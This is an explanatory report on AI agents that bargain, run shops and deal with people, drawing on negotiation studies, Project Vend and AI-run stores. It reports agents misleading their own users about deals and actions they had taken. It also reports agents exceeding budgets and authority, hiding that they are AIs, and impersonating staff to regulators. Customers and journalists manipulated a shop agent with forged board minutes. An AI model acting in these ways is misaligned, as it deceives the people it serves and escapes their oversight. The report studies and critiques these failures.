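The participants were volunteers who work for an AI company, and they traded with colleagues using money from their employer. They had little reason to cheat each other and may have been unusually fond of the technology, so the 46% who said they would pay for such a service can't be treated as representative of the general public. Anthropic also sells the better model, which got better prices. Because models were assigned at random, the price gap is more convincing than the enthusiasm, but the comparison covered only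 two models from one company, in a friendly market for cheap second-hand goods.

### Broken budgets and endless haggling

An earlier experiment used more models and far more expensive goods. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and ran negotiations over 50 of them for *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget.

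The researchers used five budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. They stopped any negotiation that reached 30 rounds. This study produced the earlier findings that agents with generous budgets tend to pay more, and that weak agents with low budgets may keep asking for a lower price until the talks stall.

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its owner by comparing negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller with ones in which a weaker model replaced it on one side. Weak sellers got 9.5% less on average, and the worst, GPT-3.5, got 14.1% less. Weak buyers paid roughly 2% more. These averages cover only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average payment was well over $1 million, so house sales dominate them.

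The paper describes these figures as lost earnings, but they measure the drop in price, and a seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a shop buys a phone for $80 and normally sells it for $100, a 14% lower price cuts its profit from $20 to $6, a drop of 70%.

In tests with GPT-3.5, the choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In Project Deal the two effects were almost equal, so it is too early to tell Ruth that she needs a better agent for selling than for buying.

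Some agents also broke the limits they were given. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, bought over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other models ranged from 0.4% to 4.8%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, which negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases when buyers had the lowest budget.

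High budgets caused a different mistake, with buyers sometimes accepting prices above the retail price printed in their own instructions. Some sellers asked how much the buyer could spend and, when a buyer answered, raised their offers towards that amount.

In a deadlock, the agents used all 30 rounds without agreeing or giving up. At the lowest budget, no price could have suited both sides, so a good agent would have ended the negotiation after a few messages.

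Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI in June 2025 that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase, and advised people to use agents mainly to search for information. The models in the study were already a mix of new and old by then. Newer models make far fewer of these blunders. A simple software check that compares the price with the budget could stop an agent from overspending.

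### Better models, different bargainers

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a supplier had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Large companies already automate some negotiations with suppliers. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

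The cheapest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the flagships. The flagships also achieved 98.9% of the surplus possible under the most valuable contract, while the cheapest models achieved 91%. These figures exclude losses from delay. The agents took about three rounds on average, where perfect bargainers would have needed 1.25, and a steep penalty for each round would cancel much of the gain.

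However, a better model did not reliably get a larger share. When the same model played both sides, the buyer received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. Within one company's range, the stronger model could still do better, as in Project Deal. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

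Someone who picks an agent by its general test scores could end up with one that scores well but concedes too much. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique et al., 2025) found that six models available in late 2025 differed in how well they negotiated. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, despite general test scores close to those of GPT-4.1. In a game about splitting a pot of money, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83 out of 100 when it made the first offer to GPT-4.1 mini.

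First offers seem to matter a great deal. When Ríos and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro bargain with itself, the rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.91, and with Claude 4.5 Sonnet it was 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match). Some of this correlation may arise because the researchers rescaled both prices using the same pair of reservation prices. But the ruby in Project Deal followed the same pattern. Opus asked for $60 and interested buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk the price down to $35. Ríos and colleagues also noticed that sellers favoured round numbers such as 50 whatever the item had cost them, a habit that a counterparty could learn to exploit.

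Patience had an even larger effect in Liang and Xu's experiment. They told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain. An agent's patience depends on its instructions rather than on its user's circumstances, so Ruth could tell her agent to negotiate as if she had all month even if she wants the bicycle gone by Friday. It is uncertain how well this would work, because the agents in the experiment knew each other's patience for certain, which a real buyer's agent would not, and the best setting differed by model and role.

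A larger comparison suggests that capability still helps on the whole. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably improve its results, but as models became more capable, pairs of agents created more value together. Stronger agents also took more from weaker ones, so a stronger agent on the other side might find Ruth a better arrangement and still leave her with less than she would have got from an agent as capable as her own.

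### When the user takes part

In all of these experiments, the agents received their instructions and then negotiated alone. Ruth would probably want to hear how things were going. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user stays involved, using an experimental system called PRESENT. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games, which included selling a bicycle, selling a used car, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies.

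The same model always represented both sides. In the comparison runs, each agent's prompt contained its user's preferences, and the agent had no one to consult. In the other runs, GPT-5.6 Terra played the user of one of the agents. The user briefed the agent, answered its questions during the negotiation, and approved or refused the final deal, but couldn't see the two agents' messages to each other.

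Agents working with a user achieved payouts 13.7% higher on average than agents working without one. When the user took part only in the opening consultation and then gave neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain was 7%. When the user gave neutral replies from the start, the gain disappeared (−0.3%). So roughly half the benefit came from the opening consultation, which takes the user little time, and the rest came from answering the agent's questions along the way.

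Agents acting for a user held out longer, making five offers on average instead of three. They also made smaller concessions and, in some games, asked for more at the start. The gains were largest in games where one side could gain only at the other's expense, at 35.8% in a simple sale and 25.9% in splitting $100. In the two games where both sides could gain by swapping things they valued differently, the effect was not significant.

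Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from getting a larger share of the same total value. Only one side had a user in these runs, and Ruth would probably gain less if the buyer were also coaching an agent.

The simulated users also knew exactly what every outcome was worth to them and could answer at once. Real people may be less helpful. In *Choose Your Agent*, the bargaining experiment with human participants mentioned earlier, people who had the final say over an agent's proposals often changed or ignored good ones, and the group as a whole gained only when the agent acted as a delegate.

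### Misconduct that the price doesn't reveal

Pan and colleagues also examined what the agents wrote and found that in 14.3% of the negotiations with a user, the agent misled that user at least once. Most often, in 13% of negotiations, it misreported the state of the talks. Less often, it claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as sending a counteroffer, or invented a reason to hurry.

In one negotiation over how to divide hats, books and a ball, the other side offered the user both hats and nothing else. The agent reported that the user would get both hats and the ball, and the user approved. The agent then recognised its mistake in its private reasoning, but told the user that the system was asking it to confirm a different deal. The user refused only because the software had attached the actual terms to the request for approval.

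Agents' misconduct towards the other side also became more common when they had a user, rising from 2.6% of negotiations to 5.5%. It included false statements about earlier offers, made-up urgency and promises about things that were not up for negotiation. Longer negotiations gave agents more chances to misbehave, but that accounted for only about a third of the increase.

Much of this may be carelessness. An agent that says the buyer raised an offer by $1,000 when the increase was $200 might have subtracted wrong, but the study counts that along with pressure that looks deliberate. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled these cases. Its labels matched a human annotator's fairly well, but the comparison covered only 20 negotiations, so the exact rates are less certain than the differences between models.

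| Model | Change in payout with a user | Misled its user | Misconduct towards the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
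| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

An agent's payout doesn't show how often it misleads its user. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus gained almost the same amount from having a user, but the Qwen model misled its user three times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first by payout but misled its user in half its negotiations.

Payouts also don't reveal misconduct in individual negotiations. Having a user raised both payouts and misconduct, but within the same setting, agents that misbehaved did about as well as agents that didn't, with a correlation between misconduct and payout of at most 0.03. A sale price doesn't show how the agent got its user to agree. In one case, an agent urged its user to accept an offer by claiming that the seller would not go any lower, which the seller had never said. If Ruth's agent did the same with a buyer's offer of $48, the record would show an ordinary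 sale at $48. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the agent's messages to Ruth with its messages to the buyer.

Asking for approval gave agents more opportunities to mislead. In a follow-up with four of the models, removing the final approval step cut the share of negotiations in which agents misled their users from 13.4% to 4.3%. This doesn't justify removing approval, since the user in the hats negotiation caught the false report at that step. Letting users read the agents' conversation with each other did not reduce the misconduct (13.9%), but it does let them check the agent's claims.

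Even users who said nothing of substance changed how agents behaved, and agents misled these users in 8.6% of negotiations. Pan and colleagues don't know why a user's mere presence has this effect, and they have not yet tested for it with real people.

Agents negotiating for a user also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. One agent told the other side that a target was non-negotiable, although its user had called it "a strong target, not a hard minimum". Pan and colleagues did not count this as misconduct because human negotiators routinely bluff this way. But the bluffing was only weakly related to better payouts, and Ruth might lose a buyer over a limit she never set.

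### Would unequal agents make people more unequal?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways people's access to agents can differ: whether they have one, how good it is, and how many they can run. A retailer could beat Ruth on all three. Its agent might use a more expensive model, have years of sales data and negotiate with thousands of customers at once.

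The experiments give some support to the fear that such differences will cost people money. Weaker agents got worse prices in Project Deal and in the study by Zhu and colleagues, and these losses are separate from the differences in prompt-writing skill that Imas and colleagues found. Providers have a commercial reason to keep their best agents for customers who pay more. If people don't notice they are losing, they won't switch to a better agent or demand one, so competition between providers would do little to correct the problem.

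But unequal bargaining is older than AI. Some people enjoy haggling and some would rather overpay than ask for a discount, and companies already employ professional negotiators while their customers do not. A cheap agent could help the people who currently get the worst deals. Sharp and colleagues point out that running a given model keeps getting cheaper, and that a "good-enough" tier may be adequate for most tasks. Consumers' agents could also compare prices and flag deceptive offers that the consumers would have missed.

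Training an agent specifically to bargain may narrow the gap further. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took a mid-sized open model with 30 billion parameters and had it practise buying 802 products from another copy of the model. After each deal it received a reward of

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

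The folding bicycle had a budget of $70 and a cost of $30, so buying it at $38 would earn the agent 32/40 = 0.8, and buying it at $65 would earn 5/40 = 0.125. Walking away earned zero and offering more than the budget earned −1, which gave the agent a strong incentive to stay within budget.

At first the model opened with offers close to its full budget. It soon learned to start very low, then for a while made offers so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It finally learned to argue for its low offers and make concessions when necessary. By the end of training, it captured more of the surplus than leading models over ten times its size, and it still did well against stronger and more hostile sellers than those it had trained against.

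This experiment is good evidence that ordinary people won't always need the most expensive model to get a decent price. It is weaker evidence that they will be on equal terms with businesses, because the seller in the experiment did not learn while the buyer improved, whereas a real retailer can train its own agent in the same way.

Cheap agents will probably catch up with expensive ones at avoiding blunders sooner than at bargaining. An agent either stays within a budget or it doesn't, and in Liang and Xu's tests the mid-range models were already nearly as reliable as the flagships. In bargaining, an agent's share of the surplus depends on how it compares with the other side's agent. If everyone's agent improves by the same amount, the better one may still get $35 of the $40. So far there is no sign of a level at which extra ability stops helping, although Liang and Xu's results show that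 the most capable model isn't always the one that gains.

None of these studies shows that richer people would get richer as a result. Anthropic assigned its models at random, and most of the other experiments used agents that had no human owners. Many consumers, rich and poor, may use the same agent to bargain, because Meta's popular Muse is free. The larger gap could well be between consumers and companies, because companies negotiate often enough to justify the cost of a specialised agent. Ruth still has some protection if she can go elsewhere, because even a seller with a very good agent can't charge her much more than the shop next door. In shops with fixed prices, there is nothing to negotiate.

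*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies for inequality between agents and says neither is likely to be easy. One is a baseline service that gives everybody a competent agent. The other is a system of credentials, so that an agent deals only with agents of similar ability. Credentials would need a reliable measure of bargaining ability, which is hard to define when a model can be a good buyer and a poor seller. They would also shrink the market, so Ruth might lose her best buyer because his agent was much more capable than hers. The paper also argues that agents could reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms now have over their users.

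Better price information would be simpler and would help Ruth whichever agent she uses. Anthropic could see that $38 was a poor price only because the same bicycle had sold for $65 in another copy of the market. Ruth can't run her sale four times, but before she accepts an offer, a marketplace could show her what similar bicycles sold for that month.

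## People facing an AI seller or an AI buyer

Suppose a student called Tom answers the advertisement for Ruth's bicycle and finds himself haggling with her agent. He has no agent of his own, and he learned everything he knows about haggling from dealing with people.

### How an agent differs from a clerk

Many human sellers give in or stop replying after a dozen messages about $5, and a stubborn buyer can exploit that. Tom can't expect to wear down Ruth's agent this way, or to find it more willing to give in after a bad day.

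Ruth's agent may also keep everything Tom writes, including an early message saying that he could go up to $60. But an agent loses anything that falls outside its model's "context window", the limited amount of text the model can process at once, unless it has saved a note. An agent running a café in Stockholm lost track of its own past orders this way (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Tom should keep his own copy of anything Ruth's agent agrees to.

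An AI agent may promise a discount, a delivery date or a refund that its owner never authorised, whereas a shop assistant who offers 20% off usually knows whether the manager allows it. Whether the owner must honour the agent's promise is a legal question, but a buyer who crosses town has still wasted the trip if the owner then says the price was a mistake.

He might also talk the agent into a price Ruth would never have accepted. The most complete record of what customers can persuade an agent to give them comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

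### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let a model run a shop for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, it had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

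Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the prices at the till and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused their orders for sensitive items and their requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much worse at refusing requests that would lose it money. Employees talked it into giving them many discount codes, then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. Some got items for free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

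The cubes began as one employee's joke and became popular. Claudius quoted prices for them without looking up what they cost and sold many at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When an employee asked why it gave a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point. It announced it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

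Customers didn't always gain from Claudius's mistakes. For a while it told them to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. One employee offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when a six-pack cost $15 online. Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. On the morning of 1 April, it told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

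Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to give people what they asked for. If so, the problem goes beyond vending machines. A chatbot normally works for the person it is talking to, but Ruth's agent works for Ruth while it talks to Tom, and it may try to give him what he wants.

### What a supervisor and a checklist changed

Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a human to check every purchase.

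Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop all the revenue from the sale. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash's management. The two agents ran on the same model, so they shared many of the same blind spots.

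It worked better to make Claudius research the cost and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer who asked for it. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Customers got fewer bargains, but the shop could keep more of its promises.

By the end of this phase, the business rarely had a loss-making week, and it had machines in New York and London. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and the staff were getting tired of pressing for discounts.

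Claudius and Cash also kept agreeing to things they had no authority or legal right to do. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of onions for January, Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions then cost $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe the engineer the difference of $60, and if they cost less than $0.65, the engineer would pay the shop. This is a bet on the price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Cash withdrew only after another employee pointed this out.

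On another occasion, after a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered the witness a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no power to hire anyone. The mistake could have harmed an outsider who turned down other work to take the job.

### The newsroom trial

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop in their own office. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* summarises the newspaper's account, published in December 2025. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero. The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged board minutes suspending its supervisor's authority.

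The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which staff got for free. It finished more than $1,000 in the red.

These customers had a story to write and nothing to lose, and few people would forge board minutes to get free snacks, so their success doesn't show how much an ordinary shop would lose. But a shop that serves the public has to withstand even its worst customers, and the forged minutes worked against a version that already had a supervisor. Software at the till that refused any sale below cost would have prevented both giveaways, whatever Claudius had been told about its board.

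### Shops open to the public

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 to spend. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter wanted a can of Olipop, a soft drink, but the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The purchase went through after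 they cleared up the confusion, but it took more effort than a self-service kiosk would have.

Luna was no more reliable as an employer. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it wrote itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Within about a month it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Mona obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries without trouble, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Willison (2026) adds in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, though the staff expected the eggs to explode.

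In November the café was still losing money. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and running Mona often cost at least as much as the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

Small shops and cafés also fail under human owners, and Andon Labs had no human-run branch for comparison. The two businesses seem to have suffered mainly from low sales and poor buying, whereas Claudius lost money by giving in to its customers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that AI was "zero years" away from being able to run a vending machine business and two years from running something like Walmart. He also said an agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. His company has since released a platform for handing businesses over to agents, so he has a commercial interest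 in the optimistic forecasts.

### How people treat a machine

Hardly anyone would treat a newsagent the way the journalists treated Claudius. Experiments suggest that many people behave worse towards software than towards other people, although they are more lenient with it in one respect.

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), by Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal, reports two experiments with 866 people. Participants tossed coins in private and earned money according to the results they reported. They cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person, and giving the machine human features made no difference. When participants could choose, the dishonest ones preferred to report to the machine.

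*Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, found something similar for generosity. In nine experiments, people played games in which both players do well if they cooperate, but either can do better by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. Participants took advantage of an AI partner more often than a human one, even though they expected it to be just as cooperative, so distrust can't explain the difference. Karpus and colleagues later found this pattern in the United States but not in Japan, so it may depend more on culture than on anything about machines.

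An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues had 19 people respond to proposals for splitting $10. If the responder refused, neither side got anything. People often rejected low offers, such as $2, when they believed the offers came from a person, but were more willing to accept the same offers from a computer.

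These results are compatible if people feel less guilty about taking money from a machine and less angry when it tries to take money from them. Tom might then be more willing to lie to Ruth's agent about having found a cheaper bicycle down the road, but also accept a stingy counteroffer from it that he would have refused from Ruth on principle. But the experiments used simple games with small stakes, and the computer in the 2003 study had no owner who stood to lose money. Tom may feel worse about cheating Ruth's agent because Ruth would bear the loss.

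There is less evidence about the effects of an agent's manner. Even in negotiations between people, the findings conflict. *Personality engineering with AI agents* cites one study in which a warm tone led to worse results in haggling, another in which displays of positive emotion closed more deals and won concessions, and a third in which anger won concessions, but only from people with poor alternatives. Some research suggests that people respond to an AI negotiator much as they would to a human, while other research finds important differences. The paper proposes resolving these conflicts with experiments that hold an agent's warmth and dominance constant while varying who it faces, but reports none.

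In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 290 Americans to one of five situations with an AI agent whose aims differed from theirs. In two of these, the participant negotiated a salary and a starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the tougher version, a $120,000 salary was worth 6,000 points to the participant and nothing to the manager, and a $100,000 salary was worth the reverse. In the other three, the agent had a reason to hide something. For example, a sales agent could sell more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable.

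The standard agent was warm, expert, adaptable and good at inferring what the other person believed. It occasionally showed people parts of its reasoning, which the study calls transparency. Cohen and colleagues then reduced one of these qualities at a time. They ran the same situations 2,000 times, using GPT-4o to simulate the people.

The outcome depended heavily on personality when the people were simulated, but the agent's qualities mattered more when the people were real. Transparency improved real people's experience of the conversation the most. Warm agents did well against other agents in the MIT tournament, but that result may not hold with people, who may care about different things.

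The study had only 58 participants in each situation, split across five versions of the agent, or about a dozen per version. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the study provides little evidence about difficult customers. No one negotiated with a human, so it can't show whether people treat an AI manager differently from a human one.

### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

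Tom may not realise that he is writing to software. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, a company whose AI system talks to people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage a purchase or sale. Because the law requires an intention to mislead, an owner who merely doesn't mention that an agent writes her messages may not be breaking it.

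Luna shows why it is risky to let an agent decide whether to disclose that it is an AI. The shop's website advertises Andon Market as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique", since the novelty attracts customers. But when Luna was recruiting staff, it didn't tell candidates that it was an AI if it judged that knowing would put them off the job, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. An agent with a target to meet has the most to gain from hiding that it is an AI when the other person would most want to know. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona went further and impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

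Sellers can lose sales by disclosing that a caller is a chatbot. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, who were randomly assigned a chatbot or a human caller. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

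Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in a repeated game of cooperation. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human.

The sales result seems to be a better argument for the disclosure rule than against it. It shows that customers care a great deal about who is calling, and if four in five sales disappear once people know the caller is a chatbot, most of the undisclosed sales depended on a false belief. The result can also be read as an argument against disclosure, because the chatbots were competent and prejudice may have kept some customers from buying a product they would have liked.

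The loss would probably be smaller today. Luo and colleagues found a weaker reaction among customers with experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019. They also found that disclosing later in the call reduced the damage to sales, but late disclosure helps the seller by withholding the information while customers are deciding.

Neither experiment measured a negotiated price, so it isn't clear whether Ruth would get more or less for her bicycle if her agent told Tom it was an AI. He might bluff more, which would lower the price, or he might take a hard offer less personally, which would raise it.

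Tom also can't tell from the word "AI" whether the agent can keep its promises, which is what he most needs to know. With a notice such as "I'm Ruth's AI agent, and she has to approve any price," he would know to wait for Ruth's approval before setting off across town.

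## Whether people trust the agent the right amount

Ruth has to decide how much to trust her own agent. If she accepts everything it tells her, she may end up with another pair of shoes that pinch, but checking everything could take as much work as doing the shopping herself.

Most research on this problem still uses the vocabulary of *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of work on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Calibrated trust matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's abilities and leads to over-reliance, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that the navigation system was faulty, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running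 aground. Distrust falls short of the agent's abilities and leads to under-reliance. For example, some paper mill operators refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Trust can be right on average even when it is wrong for every task. Suppose Ruth's agent gets 98% of her coffee orders right but 60% of her shoe purchases. If she expects 60% for coffee and 98% for shoes, her average expectation is correct, but she orders coffee herself and lets the agent buy shoes unchecked. Lee and See therefore ask whether trust is specific to each function. They also ask how finely it follows differences in ability, which they call resolution.

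### What people feel and what they do

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Ruth could trust her agent and still buy the coffee herself because giving the instruction takes longer than clicking "reorder", or she could distrust it and use it anyway in a busy week. Workload, confidence in one's own ability and the effort of setting up the machine affect reliance separately from trust.

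Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found almost no correlation (0.01) between trusting a chatbot's answers and checking them in a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. The true value could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.17. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, so people who trust chatbots more may check slightly less. About 67% of respondents said they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it. Most respondents were students, and they reported their own checking.

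Surveys of willingness to delegate have a different limitation, because they don't measure how often an agent would fail its users. Only 9% of the people in Accenture's survey found fully autonomous purchasing appealing, but without that failure rate we can't tell whether the other 91% are too cautious.

### Scoring trust against results

A questionnaire can measure how much people trust a system. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) showed 938 people a short video about facial recognition, used either by the police or for payments, and matched their questionnaire scores to phrases such as "I mostly trust it". They treat "I trust it completely" as a warning of possible overtrust. But the score doesn't measure how well the system works, so complete trust in an excellent system would get the same score as complete trust in a terrible one.

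To measure calibration, researchers also need to know when the agent was right. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an assistant for six everyday tasks with simulated accounts and bookings. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their answer scored

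1 if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 0.50. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all of them without reading would also have scored 0.50.

The results by task are more informative. The table shows them for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution. The share who trusted each plan can be calculated from their calibration scores.

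| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight booking | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust had poor resolution, meaning it did not closely track how often the results were correct. It stayed between 79% and 94% while the rate of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. In the currency task, the assistant carried out only one of the two exchanges, yet 52% of this group trusted it even after seeing the result.

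The table also shows a weakness in the score. Someone's trust can look justified or unjustified depending on whether the researchers judge the plan or the outcome. People who trusted the plan for the Japan trip counted as well calibrated, although the assistant usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The credit card payment usually went through correctly, but people who trusted that plan counted as badly calibrated.

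He and colleagues expected people to judge the assistant better if they could edit its plans or approve its steps. Neither improved calibration overall, and people who edited the plans made some of the good ones worse. Taking part in the execution raised the success rate for the Japan trip from 6% to 23%, so involvement can improve a result without improving people's judgement of it. The study used GPT-3.5, so its error rates are out of date, but plausible plans seem to have misled people, and newer agents write plausible plans too.

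### When agreement proves little

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to how researchers measure calibrated trust. By the usual definition, trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. But studies often count how often people follow the AI's advice, which people may do for bad reasons even when the advice is good.

Suppose Ruth approves nine in ten of her agent's choices at random, without reading any of them. If the agent is right 90% of the time, her decisions will be correct in

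0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases. With an agent that is right only 60% of the time, the same habit gives 58%. Her judgement is equally useless in both cases, and the higher score comes entirely from the better agent.

An experiment can give better evidence of cause by changing the agent's reliability and measuring whether people's reliance changes too. Benk and Sokol acknowledge that researchers commonly do this, but their more basic objection is that calibration requires a known right answer and a person whose goals stay the same, and many decisions have neither. Their example is a hiker who asks for the shortest path, which turns out to be the wrong question. The hiker follows the correct advice, gets caught in a storm with no shelter and is injured.

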